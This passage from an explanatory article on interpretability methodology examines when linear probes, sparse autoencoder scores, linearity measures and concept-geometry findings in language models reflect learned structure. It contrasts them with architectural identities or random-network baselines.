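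$$\left(\cos \tfrac{2\pi m}{12},\; \sin \tfrac{2\pi m}{12}\right),$$

which places the months on a circle. A similar argument explains why linear probes can read dates and map coordinates.

Karkada and colleagues found the predicted shapes both in word embeddings trained on Wikipedia and in large language models. The months still formed a circle after they removed every sentence that mentioned two months together, because the use of many other words also varies with the time of year. Word2vec has no attention, MLPs or residual stream, so this geometry cannot depend on them. *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (2026) extends the theory to other symmetries and uses it to explain why language models place stars and other celestial objects on a sphere.

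### When a probe is certain to succeed

A linear probe may succeed on its own training examples simply because it has enough parameters to fit them. Take $n$ stream vectors in $d$ dimensions and any target numbers $y_1, \ldots, y_n$. To fit the targets exactly, a linear probe with a bias must satisfy $w \cdot h_i + b = y_i$ for each vector, which gives $n$ equations in $d + 1$ unknowns. If $n$ is at most $d + 1$ and the points are in general position (no three on a line, no four in a plane, and so on), these equations have a solution for any labels, including random ones.

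Three points in a plane illustrate this. The point $(0,0)$ has the label 1, and $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$ have the label -1. Fitting the first label requires $b = 1$, and fitting the other two then requires $w = (-2, -2)$. Any other labels for these three points would also have a solution.

If we add a fourth point, $(1,1)$, with the label 1, the probe misclassifies it with a score of -3. No other line would work either, because the scores of $(0,0)$ and $(1,1)$ add up to $w_1 + w_2 + 2b$, and so do the scores of $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$. That sum would have to be both positive and negative. This is the matching feature from earlier, with 0 in place of -1.

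A linear probe on GPT-2 small's 768-dimensional residual stream can fit any two-class labels for up to 769 points in general position. Thomas Cover proved in 1965 a theorem which implies that such a probe can still fit exactly half of all possible labellings of 1,538 such points. The animal dataset of Saurez and colleagues has 300 prompts, so a probe on the full stream could fit it perfectly even with shuffled labels. They left supervised probes out of their comparison because such probes tend to overfit.

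Karkada and colleagues observed the same effect when they trained probes to read years from word embeddings. Once a probe had as many dimensions as training examples, its training error fell to zero and its error on other years peaked. Comparisons between models have a similar problem. Yao and colleagues cite a proof that if two models have at least as many dimensions as there are samples, and their activations have full rank, no similarity measure unaffected by invertible linear transformations can distinguish them.

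A probe therefore has to succeed on examples it was not trained on, and do better than the same probe trained with shuffled labels or on a network with random weights. Even then, it shows only that the information is readable, and the model might not use it. To test whether the model does, researchers have to change what the probe reads and check whether the model's behaviour changes as predicted.

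In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) trained linear probes on Llama-3.1-8B to read the sine and cosine of a sum, with periods such as 5 and 10, from prompts such as "8+5=". They then used the same probe vectors to alter the model's representation of the sum in questions about months, weekdays and hours, none of which were in the probes' training data, and the answers shifted towards the new sum. The edits had to be ten times the size of the original signal, which suggests that these features do not fully control the answer. The algebra does not guarantee that a probe also works as a steering vector, so its success here is an empirical result.

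### Concepts that need more than one direction

Some concepts need more than one direction. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud et al., 2024) calls a feature irreducible if no rotation and shift can split it into independent parts, or into parts that are never active together. For example, a location is reducible if its latitude and longitude vary independently. Engels and colleagues clustered sparse autoencoder features from GPT-2 small and Mistral 7B and found that weekdays and months form circles in calendar order.

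To test whether models use these circles, they gave Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". They moved the weekday's point to another place on the circle and set the rest of that token's vector to its average. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole vector. They fitted the circle in only five dimensions to avoid overfitting. By the counting argument, a linear probe with a bias could place the seven weekday averages on a circle in any order if it were fitted in six or more dimensions.

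A circular representation of the days of the week contradicts the claim that every concept is a single direction, but linear probes can still read it. Two probes can recover a point's two coordinates, and a straight line can separate any one day from the other six. Engels and colleagues describe such features as linear in the sense that they occupy a low-dimensional linear subspace. The circle makes seven classes separable in two dimensions, which contradicts a step in the appendix of Saurez and colleagues that assumes seven separable classes must span six.

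The modular-division network is a clearer exception to linear reading, since a linear probe could recover only about a fifth of its answers.

A model may also have a circle without using it for a given task. GPT-2 has the weekday circle but solved only 8 of the 49 weekday problems. Llama-3.1-8B also has circles for months and weekdays, but Feucht and colleagues found that it uses ordinary addition rather than moving around them. Asked for the month six months after August, it computes 6 + 8 = 14 and then converts 14 to February. When the researchers copied the relevant part of the stream from "6+8=" into a question about months, the model tended to answer "February".

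The sum appears at layer 18, but probes could not reliably find a circle for the answer at that position until layers 22 to 25. In layer 18, 28 neurons do most of the adding. Removing them cut accuracy on ordinary addition from 95 to 24 per cent, while removing all the layer's other neurons left it at 86 per cent. The addition also relies on two-dimensional features, because the model represents the sum on circles with periods such as 5 and 10. These results do not refute the experiments on Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, which tested whether the circle supplies the starting day, not how the model adds to it.

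Researchers also disagree about whether the space between the weekdays means anything. Engels and colleagues found that "very early" and "very late" shifted a weekday's point towards the previous and next day, which suggested a continuous circle of time. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, reproduced the shifts in Llama-3.1-8B but found them small. Clock times moved a weekday by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", caused similarly small shifts.

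They then edited the weekday's vector in prompts such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around". Moving it halfway to the next day changed the predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours, while an edit of the same size along a direction outside the circle's plane changed it by one to two hours. Prompts that expressed uncertainty about the day, such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday", mostly moved the points towards the centre of the circle along the line from one day's position, rather than into the gaps between days.

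When Gupta and colleagues moved the vector around the circle in equal steps at an early layer, the later layers changed little near each weekday and rapidly in between. The model therefore seems to treat the circle as seven separate states. These states are still arranged in two dimensions, so a single direction cannot represent the weekday. However, weekdays have only seven values, and Gupta and colleagues have not yet tested concepts that vary continuously, such as colour.

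## Which interpretability findings also appear in networks that have learned nothing?

Untrained networks reproduce several familiar interpretability results, including accurate linear probes, sparse features with convincing descriptions, and activations that all point in similar directions. They mostly fail tests that require information the network has to work out from its input, such as where the pieces are in a chess game. Researchers tell these cases apart by repeating the whole analysis on the same architecture with random weights.

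### The random-weight control

A result that appears in a network with random weights may reflect structure in the input that the random layers pass on, so it need not be an architectural identity.

A random embedding matrix gives the token "Tuesday" a meaningless vector, but the vector is the same every time the token occurs. That vector remains a term in the residual stream at every later layer, whatever the weights. A probe may therefore detect "Tuesday" deep inside a network that has learned nothing. This finding is not an architectural identity, because a probe could not detect "Tuesday" if the embedding matrix gave every token the same vector.

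Random-weight models are most useful as a baseline. *Language, Not Code Abstraction* (2026), which compares small language models with recordings of brain activity, uses them to measure what training adds beyond the architecture, the tokenizer and a fitted readout. The important result is then the size of the difference between trained and random-weight models, which was large for the coupling between attention heads described earlier and is often small for probes.

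### A dead salmon and a random BERT

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found places in its brain whose signal predicted the emotions in the photographs. The analysis tested many places without correcting for the number of tests, so some passed by chance.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) repeats the exercise with BERT, an older language model, with all its weights randomized. The researchers ran 300 sentences from film reviews through the network. At each layer, they averaged the activations over each sentence and correlated the principal components of these averages with whether the review was positive. Several correlations had a p-value below 0.05. Such false positives are easy to handle, because 200 tests on pure noise would produce about ten of them, and a standard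 correction for multiple comparisons should remove them.

A linear probe also predicted the sentiment of sentences outside its training set better than chance, so the guaranteed separability described in the previous section does not explain its success. The probe probably succeeded because an average of random word vectors still reflects which words occurred, and words such as "terrible" are more common in negative reviews.

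The paper proposes comparing the trained network with many random ones instead of with guessing. If $B$ random networks go through the same analysis and $k$ of them score at least as well as the trained network, the p-value is

$$\hat p = \frac{1 + k}{B + 1}.$$

With 100 random networks, this is below 0.05 only if at most four match the trained one.

Every layer of the trained BERT predicted sentiment better than chance, but none did significantly better than 100 re-initialised copies, although the trained network's advantage grew in the later layers. For parts of speech, only the middle layers did significantly better than the copies. The other layers still contain that information, but much of it is available from the tokens themselves, since "the" is an article wherever it appears.

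The third test probed Pythia-160M for the latitude and longitude of named places. This time the researchers kept the trained embeddings and randomised only the blocks. A probe on the embeddings alone explained about 45 per cent of the variance in the coordinates, and random blocks reduced this to about 38 per cent by the last layer. The trained model's final layers clearly beat that baseline, so they do add geographical information. A comparison with guessing would have overstated how much they add, because it would have included information already in the embeddings.

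### Choosing a null model

A fully random network is one of several null models. The table lists the main ones in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* and the questions each helps answer.

| Null model | Question |
|---|---|
| All weights random | Does the result require any training? |
| Random blocks with trained embeddings | Do the layers add anything to the embeddings? |
| One block re-initialised | Does the result depend on what that block learned? |
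| Activations randomly rotated | Does the result depend on the model's own coordinates? |
| Early training checkpoint | Does the result need the rest of training? |
| Shuffled labels | Would the method fit any labels equally well? |

A poorly chosen null model can be uninformative. For example, rotating the activations does not affect an ordinary linear probe, because the probe's weights can rotate with them, but the same rotation revealed the privileged basis in the kurtosis experiments. Compute is seldom an obstacle, since several of these controls need at most one pass through the network.

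The paper distinguishes four ways in which an interpretability result can fail:

- Estimation error, where the result depends on the sample, the random seed or an uncorrected number of tests.
- Misspecification, where even the best explanation of the permitted kind fits the network poorly.
- Non-identifiability, where incompatible explanations fit equally well.
- A mismatch between measurement and claim, such as treating a readable concept as evidence that the network computes it.

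The random BERT example combines estimation error with a mismatch. Standard statistics can deal with the estimation error, and null models can deal with much of the mismatch. Neither solves non-identifiability, which the paper describes as the deepest problem.

For example, suppose a network copies its input, 0 or 1, to two nodes, A and B, and outputs 1 if either node is 1. Setting B to 0 leaves the output correct, which suggests that A is the mechanism. Setting A to 0 instead suggests that B is. The two explanations are equally small and accurate, and comparing them with a random network cannot help us choose between them. A better intervention is to set A to 1 when the input is 0. The output becomes 1, which contradicts the explanation that uses only B. The same test on B rules out the explanation that uses only A, so the mechanism must include both.

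The paper argues that many proposed improvements to interpretability methods, such as limiting a probe's capacity or adding random baselines, are already statistical remedies. This is its reply to researchers who would say that the failures call for better methods rather than more statistics. Others, including Ayonrinde and Jaburi, use simplicity and similar virtues to choose between explanations. This often helps, but it can't separate A from B, because swapping them leaves the network unchanged. The paper exempts exploratory work, which aims to find hypotheses rather than test them.

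### Sparse autoencoders on random transformers

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, applied the control to sparse autoencoders. They used Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and compared five versions of each:

- the trained model
- the model at the start of training
- a model with every weight matrix replaced by noise of the same mean and variance
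- the same, but with the trained embeddings and unembeddings kept
- a trained model that received fresh noise in place of each token's embedding, so that repeated tokens had nothing in common

For each version, they trained autoencoders on activations from 100 million tokens and sampled 100 features per autoencoder. A language model described each feature based on the passages that activated it most. The model was then given passages with some tokens marked, and it used the description to judge whether the marked tokens were the ones that activated the feature. Random guessing gives a score of 0.5.

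In Pythia-6.9B, the scores for the trained and random models overlapped, while the version with fresh noise stayed near chance. The autoencoders' reconstruction quality was also broadly similar for trained and random models. The contrast with fresh noise suggests that many descriptions succeed because a token has the same vector each time it appears. For instance, the untrained Pythia-6.9B had one feature that responded to "trainers" and another that responded to "papers", both of which are easy to describe and require no learning.

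Entropy, which here measures how widely a feature's activation spreads over different tokens, did distinguish the trained models from the random ones. A feature that responds to only one token has an entropy of zero, and one that responds equally to eight has 3 bits. Entropy rose with depth in the trained models but tended to stay lower in the random ones. Some features in the trained 6.9-billion-parameter model covered many tokens and still had accurate descriptions. In the random versions, features that covered more tokens generally had worse descriptions.

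Heap and colleagues suggest two reasons why random networks give such good scores. The first is that random layers preserve sparse structure in the data. If an input is $x = Dz$, where $z$ holds a few active features and the columns of $D$ are their directions, then a random matrix $W$ turns it into

$$Wx = (WD)z.$$

Random layers may preserve sparse structure already in their input, so that the same features are active but in new directions. They may also create structure that looks sparse. When Heap and colleagues passed sparse data and Gaussian noise through a random MLP, autoencoders could compress the two outputs almost equally well. They leave open which effect matters more in transformers.

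Defenders of sparse autoencoders have mostly accepted the result but disputed its implications. According to a reply in the forum thread *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE*, Adam Karvonen, Sam Marks and other researchers think the result is valid but partly due to the pipeline that describes and scores the features. Heap and colleagues claim only that a high average score is not evidence that an autoencoder has found what a trained model learned, not that autoencoders miss it. They add that a random network does perform a simple computation, which an autoencoder might describe correctly.

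### Tests that random networks fail

Other measures clearly separate trained from random networks. Shi and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment by Karvonen and colleagues on transformers trained to predict chess moves. Its coverage score measures how well single autoencoder features identify facts about the board, and its board reconstruction score measures how well the features together recover the board. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) looks for readable features in language models' raw coordinates, without training an autoencoder, and scores how detectable they are.

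| Test | Trained model | Random model |
|---|---|---|
| Chess, coverage | 0.48 | 0.11 |
| Chess, board reconstruction | 0.85 | 0.01 |
| Raw coordinates, Qwen 3.5-4B | 0.80 | 0.61 |
| Raw coordinates, Gemma 3-4B | 0.76 | 0.60 |
| Raw coordinates, Mistral 7B | 0.84 | 0.68 |

In chess, the position depends on the whole sequence of moves, so recognising the latest token is not enough to determine it. Even so, probes on a random model scored 0.89 at predicting whether a player could still castle, because this correlates with the number of moves played and with the notation. In the raw-coordinate study, the random models' scores stayed above 0.5 because random layers preserve similarities between embeddings. Of 175 candidate features, 11 reached the study's threshold of 0.75 in the random Mistral model, and none did in the random Qwen and Gemma models. The study used only one random initialisation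 per model.

Heap and colleagues offer another reason for the difference. Concepts in language tend to be rare, which suits a sparse autoencoder, while useful concepts in chess may not be. They note that a 2023 study of one-layer language models found that description scores distinguished trained networks from random ones. Their own results partly agree, since random models scored relatively poorly at 70 million parameters but caught up at larger sizes.

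### Randomising the autoencoder instead of the model

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) used a trained language model and randomised part of the autoencoder. Their experiment tests whether high scores depend on the directions the autoencoder learns. It can't show whether the language model has learned anything.

An autoencoder has an encoder, which determines the active features, and a decoder, which gives each feature a direction. Korznikov and colleagues froze one or the other at random values and trained the rest. In a "soft-frozen" version, the decoder directions could move only within a cosine of 0.8 of their random starting points. In the main comparison, the restricted autoencoders scored 0.87 for interpretability, against 0.90 for fully trained ones. The table gives other results for one type of autoencoder on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B.

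| Autoencoder | Variance explained | Probing with one feature | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

Probing measures how well the best single feature predicts a concept, such as the topic of a news story. Causal editing measures whether changing features can alter one fact, such as the country Paris is in, without altering others. In the often-quoted results, restricted versions of the autoencoder score 0.69 on probing and 0.73 on editing, while the trained autoencoder scores 0.72 on both. The 0.69 and 0.73 come from different restricted versions, and no single version matches the trained autoencoder on every measure.

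Across both language models and all the layers tested, fully trained autoencoders did significantly better in 21 of 30 probing comparisons and 20 of 30 editing comparisons. They explained significantly more variance in all 30. The gaps are often small, but the word "match" in the paper's abstract is too strong.

The restricted versions are also less random than they sound. The frozen decoder in the table used random directions drawn to match the covariance of the trained model's activations. With directions drawn uniformly, its probing score fell to 0.67. The soft-frozen decoder can still learn a lot, because a vector can keep a cosine of 0.8 with its starting point and reach a cosine of 0.6 with any chosen perpendicular direction ($0.8^2 + 0.6^2 = 1$). By comparison, two random directions in Gemma's 2,304-dimensional stream typically have a cosine of about 0.02. Korznikov and colleagues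 correctly calculate that a soft-frozen vector is extremely unlikely to be able to align closely with a given feature, but it can still point substantially towards one.

With a stricter limit of 0.95, which allows a cosine of up to 0.31 with a new direction, probing scored 0.64 and editing 0.68. These scores are still fairly high, which supports the main conclusion that such scores are weak evidence of correctly learned directions. A test on artificial data also supports it. With 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions and realistic frequencies, three of four autoencoder types explained about 71 per cent of the variance but recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of the features.

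Korznikov and colleagues describe their results as a criticism of current evaluations, "not a verdict against SAEs as a paradigm". Some evaluations do detect the difference. For example, Shi and colleagues report that autoencoders with a frozen decoder were markedly worse than trained ones for controlling GPT-2 small's name-picking circuit with a few edits.

A finding about a model can be stronger if it holds when random feature directions replace trained ones. *SFT Leaves a Reproducible Signature in Activation Geometry* (2026) used an autoencoder's features to detect changes that supervised fine-tuning makes to a model's activations. The effect was 15.9 standard deviations from the noise level with trained feature directions and 16.4 with random ones, so the detection does not depend on the trained autoencoder. The study tried only one random set, so other random sets might not work as well.

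### Biases that need neither data nor training

Untrained networks can also show structure when their input has none. Li, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers Are Born Biased*, fed sequences of random tokens to untrained transformers and recorded the most likely next token. If all 50,000 tokens were equally likely to be the top prediction, each would be predicted for 0.002 per cent of sequences. In a GPT-2-style model with 1.2 billion parameters, a single token was the top prediction for up to 10.2 per cent of them, and changing the random seed changed which token it was. In a small LLaMA-style model, no token exceeded 0.09 per cent, so the strength of the effect depends on the design.

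Li and colleagues traced the preference to contraction, in which the final vectors for unrelated sequences point in similar directions. The average cosine similarity between these vectors was 0.46 in a 12-layer model. It was 0.25 with only MLPs and almost zero with only attention.

The cause is the asymmetry of the MLP's activation function. Take two independent inputs to a ReLU neuron, $a$ and $b$, each drawn from a standard normal distribution. ReLU removes the negative values, so its average output is $1/\sqrt{2\pi}$ instead of 0. The expected product of the two outputs is therefore $1/(2\pi)$, and the expected square of each is $1/2$. In a wide layer, the cosine between the two output vectors is close to

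$$\frac{1/(2\pi)}{1/2} = \frac{1}{\pi} \approx 0.32,$$

although the inputs were unrelated. A symmetric function such as tanh has an average output of 0 and produces no such contraction.

Attention then amplifies the effect. In an untrained model, each head spreads its attention almost evenly, and the averaging makes vectors more alike, as in the experiments without skip connections. If vectors from the simplified ReLU layer pass through an even average over $T$ tokens, the cosine between two unrelated sequences rises to

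$$\frac{T}{T + \pi - 1},$$

which is 0.98 for 128 tokens. Real blocks contract less, partly because residual connections preserve differences between the inputs.

Contraction appears in networks with random weights, so a high average similarity between a trained model's activations is not evidence that training made them similar. The architecture does not guarantee contraction, since a network whose MLP weights were all zero would not show it.

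Some of the initial bias outlasts training. Li and colleagues trained a model on a large collection of web text and compared its responses to random input with those of its own untrained version. The correlation was small but consistently higher than for models that started from a different seed. They used this correlation to identify which initialisation a trained model came from.

Li and colleagues also connect initialisation with attention sinks, the tendency of trained models to attend heavily to the first token. When attention is even, the output at position $i$ is an average of $i$ nearly independent value vectors, so its variance is $1/i$ of the variance at the first position. The first token therefore stands out before training begins, and they argue that this contributes to the sink. But attention in the untrained model is nearly even, so the sink has to develop during training.

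## How often are reframings mistaken for discoveries?

No survey appears to have counted how often interpretability papers present a reframing as a discovery, but it does happen. In each of the two cases below, researchers reported a striking pattern that followed partly from the architecture or from their method. They also published measurements that help show how much of the pattern came from those sources.

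### What existing surveys count

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) came closest to counting these mistakes in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*. In a pilot study, they compared the wording of 186 claims in 50 interpretability papers with the evidence for each. For example, a probe can show that a concept is readable from a model's activations, but saying that the model "encodes" the concept suggests that the model uses it. They found that 53.5 per cent of the claims could be read as stronger than the method supported, or 47 per cent if conventional phrases such as "the circuit" are excused.

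Language models did most of the coding, and the papers were not a random sample. The study also measures whether a claim's wording fits its evidence, which is a different problem from mistaking a reframing for a discovery. If a team deleted a component and described the effect in careful causal language, the claim would pass even if the team never noticed that random networks show the same effect. A claim that a model "encodes" some structure would fail if the evidence came from a probe, even if the model had learned that structure.

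Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, checked whether papers state the assumptions that their causal claims need. They deliberately chose ten papers to read. None had a section on these assumptions, and five treated a score such as faithfulness as causal support without saying why. For a further 30 papers, two people coded only the titles, abstracts and publication details, so they could not tell what the rest of each paper contained.

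### Four errors

People who dismiss a result as "just a reframing" may have any of four errors in mind:

- *An identity reported as a finding.* The result follows from the equations, so measuring it in a trained model adds nothing. The invariant subspace theorem comes close to this, because its definition of a communicable feature already contains the conclusion.
- *A random default reported as learned.* The pattern is real, but untrained networks or random vectors show it too, as they do with many description scores for autoencoder features.
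- *A possibility reported as a fact.* Attention heads can write to disjoint subspaces, but someone who cites this as a description of trained heads needs measurements.
- *An old result under a new name.* The result may be true and learned, but someone else found it first.

Researchers also make the opposite mistake of treating an empirical claim as if it followed from the architecture. For example, some wrongly inferred from rotation symmetry that the residual stream's coordinates would have no special role in trained models.

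### Is a transformer secretly linear?

Razzhigaev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues (2024), in *Your Transformer is Secretly Linear*, asked how well a single matrix could predict the stream after a layer from the stream before it. Let the rows of $X$ be the stream vectors that enter a layer for many tokens, and the rows of $Y$ the vectors that leave it, both with their averages subtracted. The score is

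$$\text{score}(X \to Y) = 1 - \min_A \frac{\lVert XA - Y \rVert^2}{\lVert Y \rVert^2}.$$

A score of 1 means that a single matrix turns every incoming vector into its outgoing vector. The team found scores close to 1 in all the decoder models they tested, including GPT, LLaMA, OPT and BLOOM, and gave 0.99 as the headline figure.

But a layer adds its output to the stream, so $Y = X + D$, where $D$ holds the layer's outputs. A matrix can reproduce $X$ perfectly by copying it, so all the error comes from $D$:

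$$1 - \text{score}(X \to Y) = \frac{\lVert D \rVert^2}{\lVert Y \rVert^2}\,\big(1 - \text{score}(X \to D)\big).$$

This is an identity, and it implies that a layer with small outputs gets a high score no matter how nonlinear they are. An example is a layer that computes $0.1(x^2 - 2)$ on a stream of one number, $x$.

| | | | | | |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stream before the layer | -2 | -1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
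| Layer output | 0.2 | -0.1 | -0.2 | -0.1 | 0.2 |
| Stream after the layer | -1.8 | -1.1 | -0.2 | 0.9 | 2.2 |

The outputs lie on a parabola, and no sloping line fits them better than a flat one, so the layer's own linearity score is 0. Yet the score for the whole stream is $1 - 0.14/10.14$, or 0.986. When a layer's outputs are unrelated to the stream, the whole-stream score is 0.990 if the outputs are a tenth as long as the stream and 0.80 if they are half as long.

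Razzhigaev and colleagues noted that each block adds little compared with the length of the stream, and that linearity drops significantly once the layer's input is subtracted. They mention the drop in their abstract, but the title and the conclusion, which speaks of "inherent near-linear behavior", encourage the stronger reading that the blocks themselves are nearly linear, and citations can omit the qualification. For example, *Variance Is Not Importance* (Salfati, 2026) cites the paper as showing that transformer blocks are approximately linear, with scores above 0.99, although those scores describe the stream rather than the blocks.

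The paper still contains empirical results. The formula doesn't require layer outputs to be small, so their size in trained models had to be measured. The score for the whole stream also fell during pretraining in every model the team could follow, which suggests that training does not create the near-linearity. According to the formula, the score could have fallen because the outputs grew, because they became less linear, or both.

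The results with the layer's input subtracted are even more informative. Fine-tuning raised this linearity score in all 28 combinations of seven models and four tasks, by between 0.004 and 0.382. The team also trained small models with a penalty that pulled the vectors of successive layers together. That alone should raise the score for the whole stream, but with the input subtracted, the layers became less linear. The larger model's average on a set of language tasks also rose from 43.3 to 46.1.

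### Block linearity in 2026

Later studies measured the blocks' own outputs. Salfati fitted a linear map from each block's input to what the block adds to it. The maps explained about 95 per cent of the variance throughout GPT-2 small. In Mistral 7B, they explained 17 per cent in the first block, 58 per cent in block 15 and 93 per cent in the last.

Those figures need a baseline too. Any ReLU neuron's output splits into a linear and a nonlinear part:

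$$\mathrm{ReLU}(z) = \tfrac{1}{2} z + \tfrac{1}{2} |z|.$$

For normally distributed inputs with a mean of 0, the linear part of a ReLU's output is uncorrelated with the rest and accounts for 73 per cent of the variance, so an MLP with random weights and ReLU neurons would have a linearity of about 0.73 on these inputs. GPT-2 uses a smoothed version of ReLU. Mistral's MLPs multiply two signals together, which should lower the baseline, so some of the difference between the models may come from their design. Fitting the same maps to randomly initialised copies of the models would show how much.

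Salfati also fitted the maps on only 8,192 tokens and appears to have computed the percentages on those same tokens. With Mistral's 4,096 input dimensions, an ordinary linear fit could explain about half the variance of pure noise. Salfati's method penalises large weights, which reduces this overfitting but may not remove it.

Replacing blocks and testing on new text avoids this difficulty. When Salfati replaced Mistral's last block with a linear map, the model's perplexity rose by 1.71 (higher perplexity means worse prediction of text). Deleting only that block's MLP raised perplexity by 3.05, so the linear map preserves something useful. Replacing five blocks one after another raised perplexity by 151, because each replacement changes the inputs to later blocks and the maps no longer fit them. A block can therefore be nearly linear on the inputs it usually receives without being a linear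 function.

Explained variance can also be a poor guide to which directions matter for prediction. In GPT-2, eight directions accounted for about 95 per cent of the residual stream's variance in the middle layers, but keeping only those directions raised perplexity from 47 to 3,441.

In *Half the Nonlinearity Is Wasted*, Balogh (2026) replaced one MLP at a time with its best linear approximation. The table shows the smallest and largest increases in perplexity on held-out text among the layers tested in each model.

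| Model | Cheapest layer | Most expensive layer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Medium (first layer excluded) | 1.6% | 12.3% |
| GPT-2 Large | 0.4% | 3.7% |
| Pythia-160M | 8.6% | 117.9% |
| Pythia-410M | 3.1% | 28.6% |
| Pythia-1B | 7.4% | 31.7% |
| Pythia-2.8B | 1.9% | 513.2% |

All six models add layer outputs to a residual stream, so additivity cannot explain why some layers need their nonlinearity so much more than others. How much the nonlinearity mattered also depended on context. Balogh listed 221 tokens that seemed to need a nonlinear MLP in one set of Wikipedia articles. For the tokens that also appeared in other articles, the performance lost by linearising the MLP barely correlated with the first measurement (0.04).

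### The same problem in economics

Economists have argued about a similar case for decades. A production function predicts a country's output $Y$ from its labour $L$ and capital $K$. One popular version is

$$Y = B\, L^{a} K^{1-a},$$

where $B$ stands for technology and can change over time. It often fits national data very well, and many economists took the fit as evidence about how production works.

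In 1974, the economist Anwar Shaikh pointed out that national accounts already define output as wages plus profits, $Y = wL + rK$, where $w$ is the wage rate and $r$ the rate of profit. Write $g$ for a growth rate and $a$ for labour's share of output. Then

$$g_Y = a\,(g_w + g_L) + (1-a)\,(g_r + g_K).$$

If $a$ stays constant, adding up this growth over time gives exactly the production function above, with $B$ proportional to $w^a r^{1-a}$. The function therefore fits almost any data with steady shares, whatever process produced them. Shaikh showed this with invented data whose points spelled "HUMBUG".

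Robert Solow, whose method Shaikh had criticised, replied that the invented data would fail a stricter test in which technology has to improve at a steady rate. We can learn something from such a fit by restricting the term that would otherwise absorb every error. Subtracting a layer's input is a similar step for transformers. Both identities leave something to measure, which is how steady the shares are in the economic case and how small and linear the layer outputs are in transformers.

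### Shapes made of concepts

*The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* (Park, Choe et al., 2024) studies how models represent hierarchies such as animal, mammal and dog. It gives each concept a vector and reports that the difference between a child concept's vector and its parent's is perpendicular to the parent's vector. It also reports that categories such as mammal, bird and fish form the corners of a polytope (triangles and pyramids are examples).

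The theory assumes that adding the "animal" vector to the final stream makes animal words more likely without changing their probabilities relative to one another. The vector must then raise the logits of "dog" and "parrot" equally, so the difference between those two words' unembedding vectors is perpendicular to it. The same reasoning gives the result for parents and children. These results are identities if the assumption holds, but whether trained models have such vectors is an empirical question.

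To test it, the team took concepts from WordNet, a database that arranges English words in a hierarchy, and estimated their vectors in Gemma-2B. They first *whitened* the unembedding vectors, which means subtracting the average and rescaling so that the variance is the same in every direction:

$$g(y) = \mathrm{Cov}(\gamma)^{-1/2}\,\big(\gamma(y) - \mathbb{E}[\gamma]\big),$$

where $\gamma(y)$ is the unembedding vector of token $y$.

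*The geometry of feelings and nonsense in large language models*, a forum post, applied the team's code to emotions and to arbitrary lists of words such as "toaster", "penguin" and "cactus". The plots again showed right angles and polytopes. The critics later obtained the same shapes from a random, untrained unembedding matrix.

Whitening explains much of this. If the stream had at least as many dimensions as the vocabulary has tokens, whitening would make the token vectors nearly perpendicular and equally long. With that length set to 1, a concept's vector is the average of its words' vectors. A made-up concept containing "lamp" and "Tuesday" then has the vector $(\tfrac12, \tfrac12)$, and a child concept containing only "lamp" has the vector $(1, 0)$. The difference between them is $(\tfrac12, -\tfrac12)$, and its dot product with the parent is 0.

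The same holds for any list of $n$ words and any part of it. The average of the whole list has a dot product of $1/n$ with each word on it, and so also with the average of any part of the list and with itself. Its dot product with the difference between the two averages is therefore always 0. This perpendicularity comes from the overlap between the lists, whatever the words mean.

Gemma-2B has about 256,000 token vectors in only 2,048 dimensions, so they cannot all be perpendicular. Whitening still spreads them out evenly. If the whitened vectors are equally long, their total squared overlap equals the minimum given earlier for that many directions. A typical cosine is then about 0.022, whether the matrix is trained or random. The vectors for two related words can still overlap much more.

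The polytopes are even less surprising. Any three points that are not on a line form a triangle, and any four that are not in a plane form a pyramid, so the averages of a few random word lists in 2,048 dimensions will almost always form such shapes. The size of the polytopes may be more informative. A commenter who repeated the test with tokens drawn at random from Gemma's vocabulary also got polytopes, but their corners were closer to the centre than those for animals.

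### The reply and the new controls

Park, the lead author, agreed that the original experiments "lacked sufficient baselines" but disputed the critics' example of emotions. The critics had expected joy and sadness to point in opposite directions but saw them at right angles. Park noted that the critics' plot did not use an estimated vector for joy. With an estimated vector, the cosine between joy and sadness was 0.22, about ten times the typical value for random directions. A positive cosine fits the theory, since both concepts should share an "emotion" component.

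Park and colleagues also added controls to the paper. The table shows the cosine between the parent's vector and the difference between child and parent. "Shuffled" means they randomly reassigned the unembedding vectors to words. In the last two rows, they estimated each concept from a separate random 70% of its words, so the parent's sample no longer included every word in the child's.

| Vectors | Word lists | Cosine |
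|---|---|---|
| Real | Complete | Near 0 |
| Real, with a random concept as parent | Complete | Far from 0 |
| Shuffled | Complete | Near 0 |
| Real | Separate samples | Near 0 |
| Shuffled | Separate samples | About -0.2 |

The random-parent control shows that high dimensionality alone doesn't produce the result. Two unrelated, perpendicular vectors of equal length would give a cosine of -0.71, because the difference subtracts the parent's vector. But the shuffled vectors also gave a cosine near 0 with complete lists, so the original result could have come entirely from the overlap between lists.

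The evidence comes from the separate samples. With perpendicular token vectors and a child list half as long as its parent's, the expected cosine is about -0.24, close to the shuffled result. With the real vectors, the cosine stayed near 0. Different samples of animal words therefore give much the same "animal" vector, which could not happen if the words had nothing in common.

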